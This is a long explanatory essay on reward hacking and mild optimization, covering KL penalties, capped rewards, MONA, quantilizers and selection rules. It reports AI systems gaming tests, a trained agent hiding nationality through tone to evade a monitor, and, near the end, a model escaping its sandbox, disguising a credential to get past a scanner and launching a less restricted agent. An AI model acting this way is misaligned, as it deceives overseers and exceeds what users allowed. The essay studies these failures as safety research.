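In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored the KL penalty in a different form. They argue that a language model has a default persona, the character it shows when its instructions don't specify one, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other instructions. If training changes the default persona, a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt produced a persona further from the default.

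Persona-preserving regularization is a penalty that uses KL divergence to keep a reference persona unchanged. In reinforcement learning, it cut reward hacking from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

This is the most encouraging result for a restored penalty, though other groups have yet to repeat it on larger models and longer tasks. The method needs only a model whose persona is worth preserving, not a separate clean run of reinforcement learning. The contaminated models in Countdown-Code, whose hacking emerged only during reinforcement learning, would be a demanding test.

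## Can the reward, the planning horizon or the choice of answers be made mild instead?

Developers can also make optimization milder without limiting how far the model drifts. A capped reward gives the model nothing extra for scoring above the cap. With a short planning horizon, the model gains nothing from setting up a later reward. A milder way of choosing among answers doesn't always pick the one with the highest score. Each method prevents some kinds of reward hacking, but none distinguishes a program that passes faulty tests by tampering from one that passes them legitimately.

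### Capping the reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. An imaginary model has five possible outputs, and two proxy rewards score them wrongly in different ways.

| Output | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
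| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a. A maximizer would always choose output e under proxy A, for a true reward of 0.10, and output a under proxy B, for a true reward of zero.

Suppose the designers cap proxy A at 0.8. Outputs c, d and e now all earn 0.8. A maximizer no longer has a reason to prefer e to c, but it has no reason to prefer c either, even though always giving c has a true reward of 0.90 and always giving e has one of 0.10.

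A very small KL penalty would break the tie, as it does for pass-or-fail rewards in Dymetman's proof. The best policy then gives c, d and e in their original proportions, for a true reward of 0.79. A quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ would do the same, since the reference policy gives c, d or e 20% of the time. So a cap can have the same effect as $q$, as long as something else keeps the policy close to the reference policy among the tied outputs.

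The designers also have to choose the right cap. With a cap of 0.9, only d and e tie and the true reward is 0.36, while lowering the cap to 0.45 adds b to the tie and raises the true reward to 0.62. Under proxy B, no cap raises the true reward above 0.31, because the reference policy already gives the overrated output half the time.

A pass-or-fail reward is already capped at 1, so an honest pass and a tampered one tie, just as c and e do. But the cap applies to each answer separately, while training maximizes the average reward over many answers, which is the probability of passing. The machine that keeps painting cars to be more certain that one of them is pink has the same problem. If 15 of 16 answers in a GRPO group pass, the one failure gets an advantage of −3.9, and training keeps changing the model until the whole group passes. Training therefore still favors anything that passes more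 reliably, and a hack often passes more reliably than honest work.

### Stopping at a target

Designers could instead limit the average reward by ending training once the pass rate reaches a target, which is the most literal way of doing well enough and then stopping.

How well stopping at a target pass rate works depends on the task. Suppose training makes all passing answers more likely by the same factor. On the easier of the two invented coding tasks, where honest passes outnumber tampered ones by 100 to 1, a target of 50% leads to tampering in 0.5% of attempts. On the hard task, where tampered passes outnumber honest ones by 10 to 1, the same target leads to tampering in 45% of attempts. To keep tampering at 1% there, the designers would have to stop training at a pass rate of 1.1%. They can't set a sensible target without knowing roughly how often the model can succeed honestly.

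A system can also reach its target without getting better at its task. Wahi describes a commercial defect-finding system in which a revised prompt, which used vocabulary the AI judge favored, raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects did not change. Developers following a rule to stop at 80% would have stopped there and counted the work as a success.

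Waiting for the proxy reward to level off isn't safe either. In the five-output example with proxy A, the true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty rises to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls, reaching 0.40 at $\beta = 0.05$, while the proxy reward keeps rising. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 with eight samples and approaches 0.10 with thousands. The proxy reward is about 0.78 at both peaks, so stopping there would be nearly perfect in this example, but the proxy reward alone can't be used to identify that stopping point. Under proxy B, where the reference policy already scores 0.75, the true reward falls from the start.

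Wahi concludes that a stopping rule needs evidence about task quality that is protected from the optimizer. For coding, this could be a set of hidden tests, and training would end when the score on them starts to fall. But every decision based on the hidden tests reveals a little about them, so he recommends keeping a final set of tests that hasn't influenced any decision.

### Correcting one flaw at a time

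More often, developers correct the reward by removing the incentive to exploit a flaw they have found in the proxy. This doesn't reduce the optimization pressure, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed that the pressure can then move to a different flaw.

Their example is the penalty for each token that developers often subtract from the reward, because reward models tend to favour long answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 600 steps of GRPO, with a KL penalty, and compared three strengths of length penalty in four runs each. As the length penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84,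 and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy and confidence didn't change in the runs without a length penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. They looked for a similar link with flattery in 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them too. But flattery didn't change significantly in the training runs.

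Lamparth and colleagues also proved that developers can't detect this problem by testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true reward of every answer in the set. The same corrected reward, with the same scores on that set, can lead to a real improvement with one reference policy and to a new bias or a worse model with another, because the set doesn't show what the model will write after optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, for example with best-of-n sampling, and then checking other features of the answers, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias and not just moved it.

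Their experiments used learned reward models, so they don't show that the same thing happens when developers repair a set of unit tests. It probably does, because a model that can no longer edit the test file may still special-case the inputs or make the program quit early. Each repair permanently removes one hack, and if repairs eventually make solving the task properly the most reliable way to pass, further training will favour it. Until then, training pushes the model towards exploiting the remaining flaws.

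### Optimizing one step at a time

In some hacks, an agent first does something that gains nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that removes the incentive for this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

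$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an approval reward:

$$r_i^{\text{now}} + r_i^{\text{approval}}.$$

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes a single action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action is for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
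3. The training procedure reinforces the action according to this estimate and any immediate reward. Nothing that happens later affects how it treats the action.
4. The agent takes its next action, which the overseer judges in the same way.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, because the overseer approves of useful preparation. But it has no incentive to prepare in ways whose benefit the overseer can't see.

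In the coding experiment, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on validity and correctness, but not on how thoroughly they covered the task. The program's reward was the share of these tests that it passed. The agent could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and that the agent's program passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the pass rate to the test score, so thorough tests earn a total of 1.5 and trivial tests earn 1.9, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to favour trivial tests.

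Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher measured reward but wrote worse programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests, because it had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Both agents tried this hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. The rewards for both steps were capped at 1, so the result is also direct evidence that a cap doesn't prevent hacking. Unusually, they told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored.

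In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely detected this, and penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's performance dropped sharply, confirming that it used them. The agent trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

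The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With a longer horizon it learned to block the camera, while an agent that optimized a single step did not. They also added random errors to the approval reward. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were still long enough to complete it and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

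The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the result served as the approval reward. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and the hack returned.

MONA makes only the horizon mild. Within each step, the agent still looks for the action with the highest reward, and it has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about Christiano's approval-based systems. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In their coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. When a reasoning model writes one long answer and gets one reward for it, the whole answer is a single step, so MONA changes nothing.

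For a software agent that takes hundreds of actions, MONA could prevent more hacks, but someone has to judge each action. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them. The agent also loses any good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand in advance, such as move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and fix.

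### Choosing less greedily among several answers

Developers can also make the choice of answers milder after training. In the five-output example, a quantilizer's success depends heavily on $q$. The table compares its true reward on proxy A with that of best-of-n sampling with the same worst-case multiplier, $n = 1/q$.

| Multiplier | Quantilizer | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ($q = 0.2$) | 0.79 | 0.65 |
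| 25 ($q = 0.04$) | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 200 ($q = 0.005$) | 0.10 | 0.21 |

At $q = 0.2$, the quantilizer chooses from c, d and e. At $q = 0.04$, it chooses from only d and e, and at $q = 0.005$ it always gives e. The quantilizer's guarantee helps explain the pattern. Proxy A overrates the reference policy's outputs by 0.023 on average, so it can overrate the quantilizer's outputs by at most 0.11 at $q = 0.2$ and 0.57 at $q = 0.04$. At $q = 0.005$ the bound is 4.5, which rules nothing out because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

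With proxy B, the average error is already 0.45 under the reference policy, and a quantilizer with any $q$ up to 0.5 always gives *a*, which has a true reward of zero. Wahi also tried a restricted way of shifting the policy, meant to resemble rewriting a prompt, and found the same asymmetry. At the limit of this method, the true reward was still 0.60 with proxy A but only 0.04 with proxy B. These calculations illustrate how much the choice of $q$ can matter, but they prove nothing about real models, because the values are invented and others would give different results.

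Several methods take the same basic approach as best-of-n sampling but choose less greedily. The simplest is soft best-of-n sampling, from Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. The model writes $n$ answers, and a program picks answer $a_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{R(a_i)/\beta}}{e^{R(a_1)/\beta} + \dots + e^{R(a_n)/\beta}}.$$

This becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the program picks at random when $\beta$ is very large. With enough samples, the results match the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, without any training. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between soft sampling's output distribution and that policy is at most $\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$. About 730 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.05 nats at $\beta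 = 0.2$, and about 40 do at $\beta = 0.434$. Soft sampling also has the KL penalty's weakness. On proxy A, its true reward peaks at roughly 0.67 when $n$ is large.

Hedging the choice of answers requires measuring how strongly to select. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, as selection gets stronger, true reward under best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once, so if it rises and then falls, a simple search can find the peak. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-n sampling, the peak is where true reward and proxy ranking are uncorrelated among the selected answers. Beyond that point, answers with higher proxy scores tend to be worse.

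In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n sampling. In another test, where some proxies were misleading throughout, the best setting was not to select at all. HedgeTune needs true scores once, for calibration. These could come from a judge too expensive for everyday use, but HedgeTune can't be tuned if no such judge exists.

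### Pessimism about high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explained why taking more samples eventually makes best-of-n sampling worse. More samples make it more likely that a good answer is among them, but also that a badly overrated one is. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the proxy's average squared error under the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so the average squared error of the chosen answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and their average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss can grow this fast. Even with the best $n$, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while better methods can achieve a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constant factors, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001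 for the better methods.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large increases in probability more heavily. It multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$w(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{R(a) - t}{\beta}\right),$$

where the threshold $t$ makes the average multiplier equal to 1. As in a quantilizer, answers below a threshold are never chosen. Above the threshold, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can't exceed $1 + 1/\beta$. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it puts limited trust in high scores. Applied to proxy A, the formula gives a true reward of up to 0.76, compared with 0.68 for best-of-n sampling and 0.79 for the quantilizer.

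They tested the method on school maths problems with an open reward model. As the number of samples increased, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n sampling, but rose and then levelled off with pessimistic selection. It levelled off because the proxy reward of the selected answers stopped increasing at a point determined by $\beta$.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither approach suits every question. If very few answers score near the maximum, hard selection is needed to find them and carries little risk. If many do, hard selection mostly picks out the answers whose scores are most exaggerated, and pessimism is safer. (They call the second case heavy-tailed. It differs from the heavy tails in catastrophic Goodhart, where scores have no maximum.)

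Their method looks at the highest scores for each question and estimates a number $\kappa$, which is larger when more answers crowd near the maximum. It then sets

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the median of $\kappa$ across all questions. At $\alpha = 1$ the method is the same as soft best-of-n sampling, at $\alpha = 2$ it is the pessimistic rule, and a typical question gets 1.5.

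Hsu and colleagues tested *Best-of-Tails* on maths and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. With many samples, best-of-n and soft best-of-n sampling typically reached higher proxy rewards but gave fewer correct answers. Pessimistic selection avoided this decline in accuracy but stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* reached a higher peak accuracy than pessimistic selection and did not decline afterwards. Its estimate of $\kappa$ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples.

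All of these rules work best when the proxy gives a range of scores and its worst errors are at the top. With a pass-or-fail reward, every passing answer gets the same score, so the rules differ only in how much they raise the chance of a pass. On the hard coding task, they would all leave tampered passes ten times as common as honest ones. The calculation of $\kappa$ also fails, because it divides by an answer's distance from the maximum score, which is zero for every pass.

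### Training on filtered answers

Choosing from many answers for every question takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead make the choice once and train the model to imitate the selected answers. Hsu and colleagues mention several methods that do this with best-of-n samples. If developers draw answers from the reference policy and keep the top fraction $q$, and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, the result is a $q$-quantilizer. Carey built his quantilizers this way from human demonstrations.

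*Countdown-Code* comes close to testing filtered training in language models, although the training answers came from a different model. Models trained to imitate passing solutions, a few of which were hacks, almost never hacked until they were also trained with reinforcement learning. A single round of filtering therefore led to much less hacking than the repeated selection that followed.

The number of rounds matters because the multipliers compound. If each round starts from the model the previous round produced, $k$ rounds can make an answer up to $(1/q)^k$ times as likely as it was at the start. On the hard coding task, this compounding quickly goes wrong at $q = 0.1$.

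| Rounds of filtering | Honest pass | Tampering | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.89% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

Each round alone is mild, but after three rounds the model tampers as often as if the developers had kept only passing answers from the beginning. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar selection for hundreds or thousands of steps. To use filtering as mild optimization, a developer would have to fix the total multiplier in advance and stop when the rounds reached it. Going back to the original reference policy for every round would also keep the multiplier at $1/q$, but then later rounds would only add more examples.

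### Does limiting effort limit hacking?

Reasoning models have settings that resemble the limit on effort Yudkowsky wanted. Users can often choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, and developers can set a maximum number of tokens.

In selection, effort is the number of answers the model writes, and the experiments of Huang and Hsu show that its effect on hacking depends on the selection rule. Under best-of-n sampling, more effort eventually leads to worse answers. Under pessimistic selection, $n$ controls the effort and $\beta$ controls the optimization pressure, so a developer can use far more computing power without selecting any harder. Limiting effort is therefore only an indirect way to limit optimization pressure.

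A token budget during training could make hacking more or less common, depending on whether the hack or the honest solution is shorter. If the budget is too small for an honest solution but large enough for a one-line hack, only the hack can earn the reward. But a tight budget should reduce hacks that take a lot of work, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code in METR's tests.

The training results on length limits are inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues' length limit barely reduced accuracy, but they used maths problems with a reliable checker, so there was little to hack. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made the model worse, but their reward came from a flawed learned model.

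An effort setting that users choose after training also can't undo what the model has already learned. A model that has learned a one-line hack needs very little reasoning to use it. Letting the model stop and flag the task for a person, however, greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. A token budget also ends the attempt, but the model then fails unless it has already found some way to pass.

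## Would mildly trained models act mildly, and could they still do hard tasks?

Mild training doesn't guarantee a mild model. A KL penalty, a capped reward or an early stop limits only the optimization pressure during training, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to limit how hard the finished model pursues a goal.

How hard a system is trained and how hard it optimizes when it acts can differ widely, as chess programs show. A neural network may train on millions of games and then pick its moves without looking ahead, while a hand-written program with no training may search many moves deep. The same can happen with language models. Suppose a model that has only learned to imitate text behaves relentlessly in one attempt out of 20, because some of the people who wrote the text were relentless. Making it behave that way every time takes only $\log 20$, or about 3 nats of KL divergence, which a fairly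 tight limit would allow. Conversely, strong training pressure would produce mild behaviour if a developer trained a model for thousands of steps on a reward for stopping once the job is done.

### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argued that ordinary training usually doesn't produce a reward optimizer. He uses that term for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He expects training not to produce one because reward only strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived.

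Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. It would also strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had any, but Turner sees no reason to expect them early on. If the training room has blue walls, the robot could just as well come to care about blue walls.

Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it need not produce agents whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes without producing animals with that goal. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably comes with it, such as reaching the trash can. A robot that already cares about clearing up trash also has a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

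Turner restricted his argument to policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. A commenter who partly agreed pointed out that developers typically use these methods to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner also admitted that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model. Training now usually starts that way, which weakens his argument, because a language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied fit this possibility, since they sided with the grader more as training went on.

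Even if Turner is right, trained models might not be mild, because his argument is about what a model pursues, not how hard it tries. A model that cares only about clearing up trash, or about getting tests to pass, could still take extreme measures to do it.

### Does training on hard problems make a model persistent?

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems with impressive enough abilities will "want" things. They mean that such a system reliably steers towards certain results, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, not that it has feelings. In their view, persistence is part of being able to solve hard problems.

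Yudkowsky had made a similar claim about OpenAI's o1 in his 2024 post *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Some of the software in a hacking exercise was broken, which made the exercise look unwinnable, but o1 won it anyway. He argued that nobody could build an equally simple o1 that keeps trying new approaches to a hard question but gives up at an obstacle like this. A developer might reply that such a model needn't be as simple as o1, as long as further training can produce it.

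OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides some evidence on this. It describes an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work. The new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways out.

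In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and it found a way to do so. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly. Other participants later used the improvement. The model went beyond the scope its user had set, but this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, since the solution was genuine.

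Another case did involve cheating. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to retrieve them. When an automatic scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get past it. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

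Persistence alone can make a model more likely to get around a restriction, even if nothing else about the model changes. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after five attempts gets around the restriction about 5% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts does so about 87% of the time. Longer tasks allow more attempts, which adds optimization pressure during use that a limit on drift during training doesn't directly control.

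Earlier models were less persistent, but they also hadn't found any weaknesses in the sandbox. Their mildness may have been partly a lack of ability, as Taylor and colleagues said of the systems of 2016.

### Can developers keep the persistence and lose the overreach?

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and tried to do this. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction is a much easier problem to fix than a drive to get around it. But forgetting can't explain the disguised credential, because the model's stated aim was to get past the scanner.

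OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

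These results suggest that persistence and overreach are partly separable, contrary to the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's claim. But the model may not have repeated the same actions in the replays, and OpenAI gives no figures for how well it still solved hard problems. Much of the improvement may also have come from the monitor, which restrains a model without making it mild.

Later events were less reassuring. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

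### What if a mild agent uses a stronger helper?

Yudkowsky's worry about stability was that a mild agent might build a strong optimizer because doing so takes little effort. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also from the book's supplement, compares such agents to lazy people. Most lazy people can't easily create servants who are smarter and more driven than they are, so their laziness has never been tested in this way.

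AI agents now have a limited version of this option, since they can start other agents. In one incident that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the model was trying to reach a project-management tool and launched a second coding agent in a less restricted mode, although the job didn't require it. OpenAI considered the incident minor, and the second agent wasn't a stronger optimizer. But the incident shows that an agent can easily hand work to a system with fewer limits.

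A quantilizer gives less protection now that running a powerful search program or another model is an ordinary part of software work. It rarely builds a maximizer if its reference policy almost never does, which was a natural assumption in 2016. If the reference policy runs such a program or model in one attempt out of ten, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so every time.

Requiring every helper to be equally mild isn't enough either, because the multipliers compound across agents as they do across steps. A chain of $k$ 0.1-quantilizers can make a particular combination of instructions and responses up to $10^k$ times as likely as it would be under their base distributions. To keep the multiplier at 10, the whole chain would have to share a single limit, and each agent would need a record of how much of it the others had used.

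*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* gives a more general reason for pessimism. It argues that a planner that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little, creates nothing that pushes harder, and doesn't try too hard to get the amount exactly right. Training has to teach each of these limits, and the agent has to keep them when it changes itself or creates a helper. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a recurring lesson of the research, not as a measured result. The argument is plausible for a system that redesigns itself, but it less clearly applies to a model whose developers have frozen its weights and control its tools.

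### The cost when the reference policy almost never succeeds

As in the two coding tasks, mildness costs more the less often the reference policy succeeds. Let $p$ be the chance that the reference policy solves a task, and $s$ the success rate that the developers want. However they select, at least one of the solutions must then become at least $s/p$ times as likely, since otherwise the solutions' probabilities couldn't add up to $s$. If the reference policy causes a disaster with probability $d$, a quantilizer that just reaches the desired success rate has the guarantee

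$$P(\text{disaster}) \leq \frac{s\,d}{p}.$$

If the reference policy solves a task once in a million attempts and the desired success rate is 90%, the multiplier is 900,000. If the reference policy also causes a disaster once in a million attempts, the guarantee allows disasters in up to 90% of attempts, so it is practically useless. To guarantee a disaster rate of at most 1%, the reference policy would have to cause a disaster at most once in 90 million attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 270 million attempts without a disaster.

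The bound describes the worst case, in which selection favours disasters as strongly as it favours solutions. A real quantilizer might be much safer, but the theorem can't show that.

Breaking a task into steps saves computation but doesn't restore the guarantee. If the reference policy gets each of a task's six steps right one time in ten, best-of-n sampling needs about 2.3 million complete attempts to succeed 90% of the time. If a program can check every step, 39 attempts per step are enough, or 234 in all. But the worst-case multiplier for the whole sequence is then $39^6$, about 3.5 billion.

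### Would it help to improve the model in stages?

Developers could instead train the model in stages, raising the success rate tenfold each time. After each stage, they would test the new model, remove any harmful behaviour they found, and use the result as the reference policy for the next stage. Six stages with $q = 0.1$ would take the model from one success in a million to nearly reliable success, and no single stage would make any action more than 10 times as likely.

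As with DeepSeek's resets and repeated filtering, changing the reference policy improves safety only if the developers have good reason to trust the new one.

Suppose each stage makes a hidden fault 10 times as common, the most the bound allows, and the developers then find and remove a fraction $c$ of it. Its frequency changes by a factor of $10(1-c)$ per stage, so they must remove at least 90% each time to stop it from growing.

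| Share of the fault removed at each stage | Frequency after six stages, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 times |
| 50% | about 15,600 times |
| 90% | unchanged |
| 95% | about one sixty-fourth |

The Claude models that reviewed known cheating for Zhong and colleagues caught only 42–65% of it on software repair tasks. If developers removed faults at that rate, six stages could still make them between roughly 1,800 and 38,000 times as common. (This worst case applies only while the fault is rare, since no probability can exceed 1.)

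The method also assumes that people can still judge the model's work once it solves problems they can't, and that faults missed by one inspection are no harder to find at the next. The second assumption is doubtful, because inspections tend to miss the faults that are harder to find. The method also needs a series of intermediate abilities, each useful and testable. Many tasks probably have such a series, but a discovery that depends on a single unlikely idea may not.

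OpenAI allowed limited use of the model, paused it, retrained the model and then restored access, which resembles one stage of this process. Such a cycle is easier to manage when the failures are visible and reversible, as a public submission on GitHub was.

### When does a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied the opposite case, an agent with no restraint. The agent's objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the proxy reward in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

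They measure catastrophe against two baselines, both on a scale of true reward from −1 to 1:

- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. The same robot, now superintelligent, might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score.

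They assume that $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, so in this model only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this plan, but not every plan like it.

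The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information $I$, in bits, that the proxy reward must contain about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

$$I \geq \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right).$$

The divergence compares two biased coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown, and it measures roughly how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The symbol $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and the attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. When $p_{\text{att}}$ is small, most safe outcomes turn out to be impossible in the actual environment, so the proxy must contain information about many alternatives.

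Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is too demanding to meet in practice. In the coding example, an outcome is everything the agent will observe in the future, so describing one might take terabytes, and millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes only about 20 bits.

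The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on the inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. With an attainability of one in a billion, it is about 290 megabytes, which is still a modest amount of data. These inputs are invented and the bound is only a minimum, so a proxy of that size might not be safe. But the examples show that the theorem alone doesn't make safe objectives impractical. Safe outcomes would also have to be extraordinarily rare or hard to attain.

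The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second theorem assumes the agent can generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave other forms of generalization to future work, though human preferences probably have more structure than either theorem assumes.

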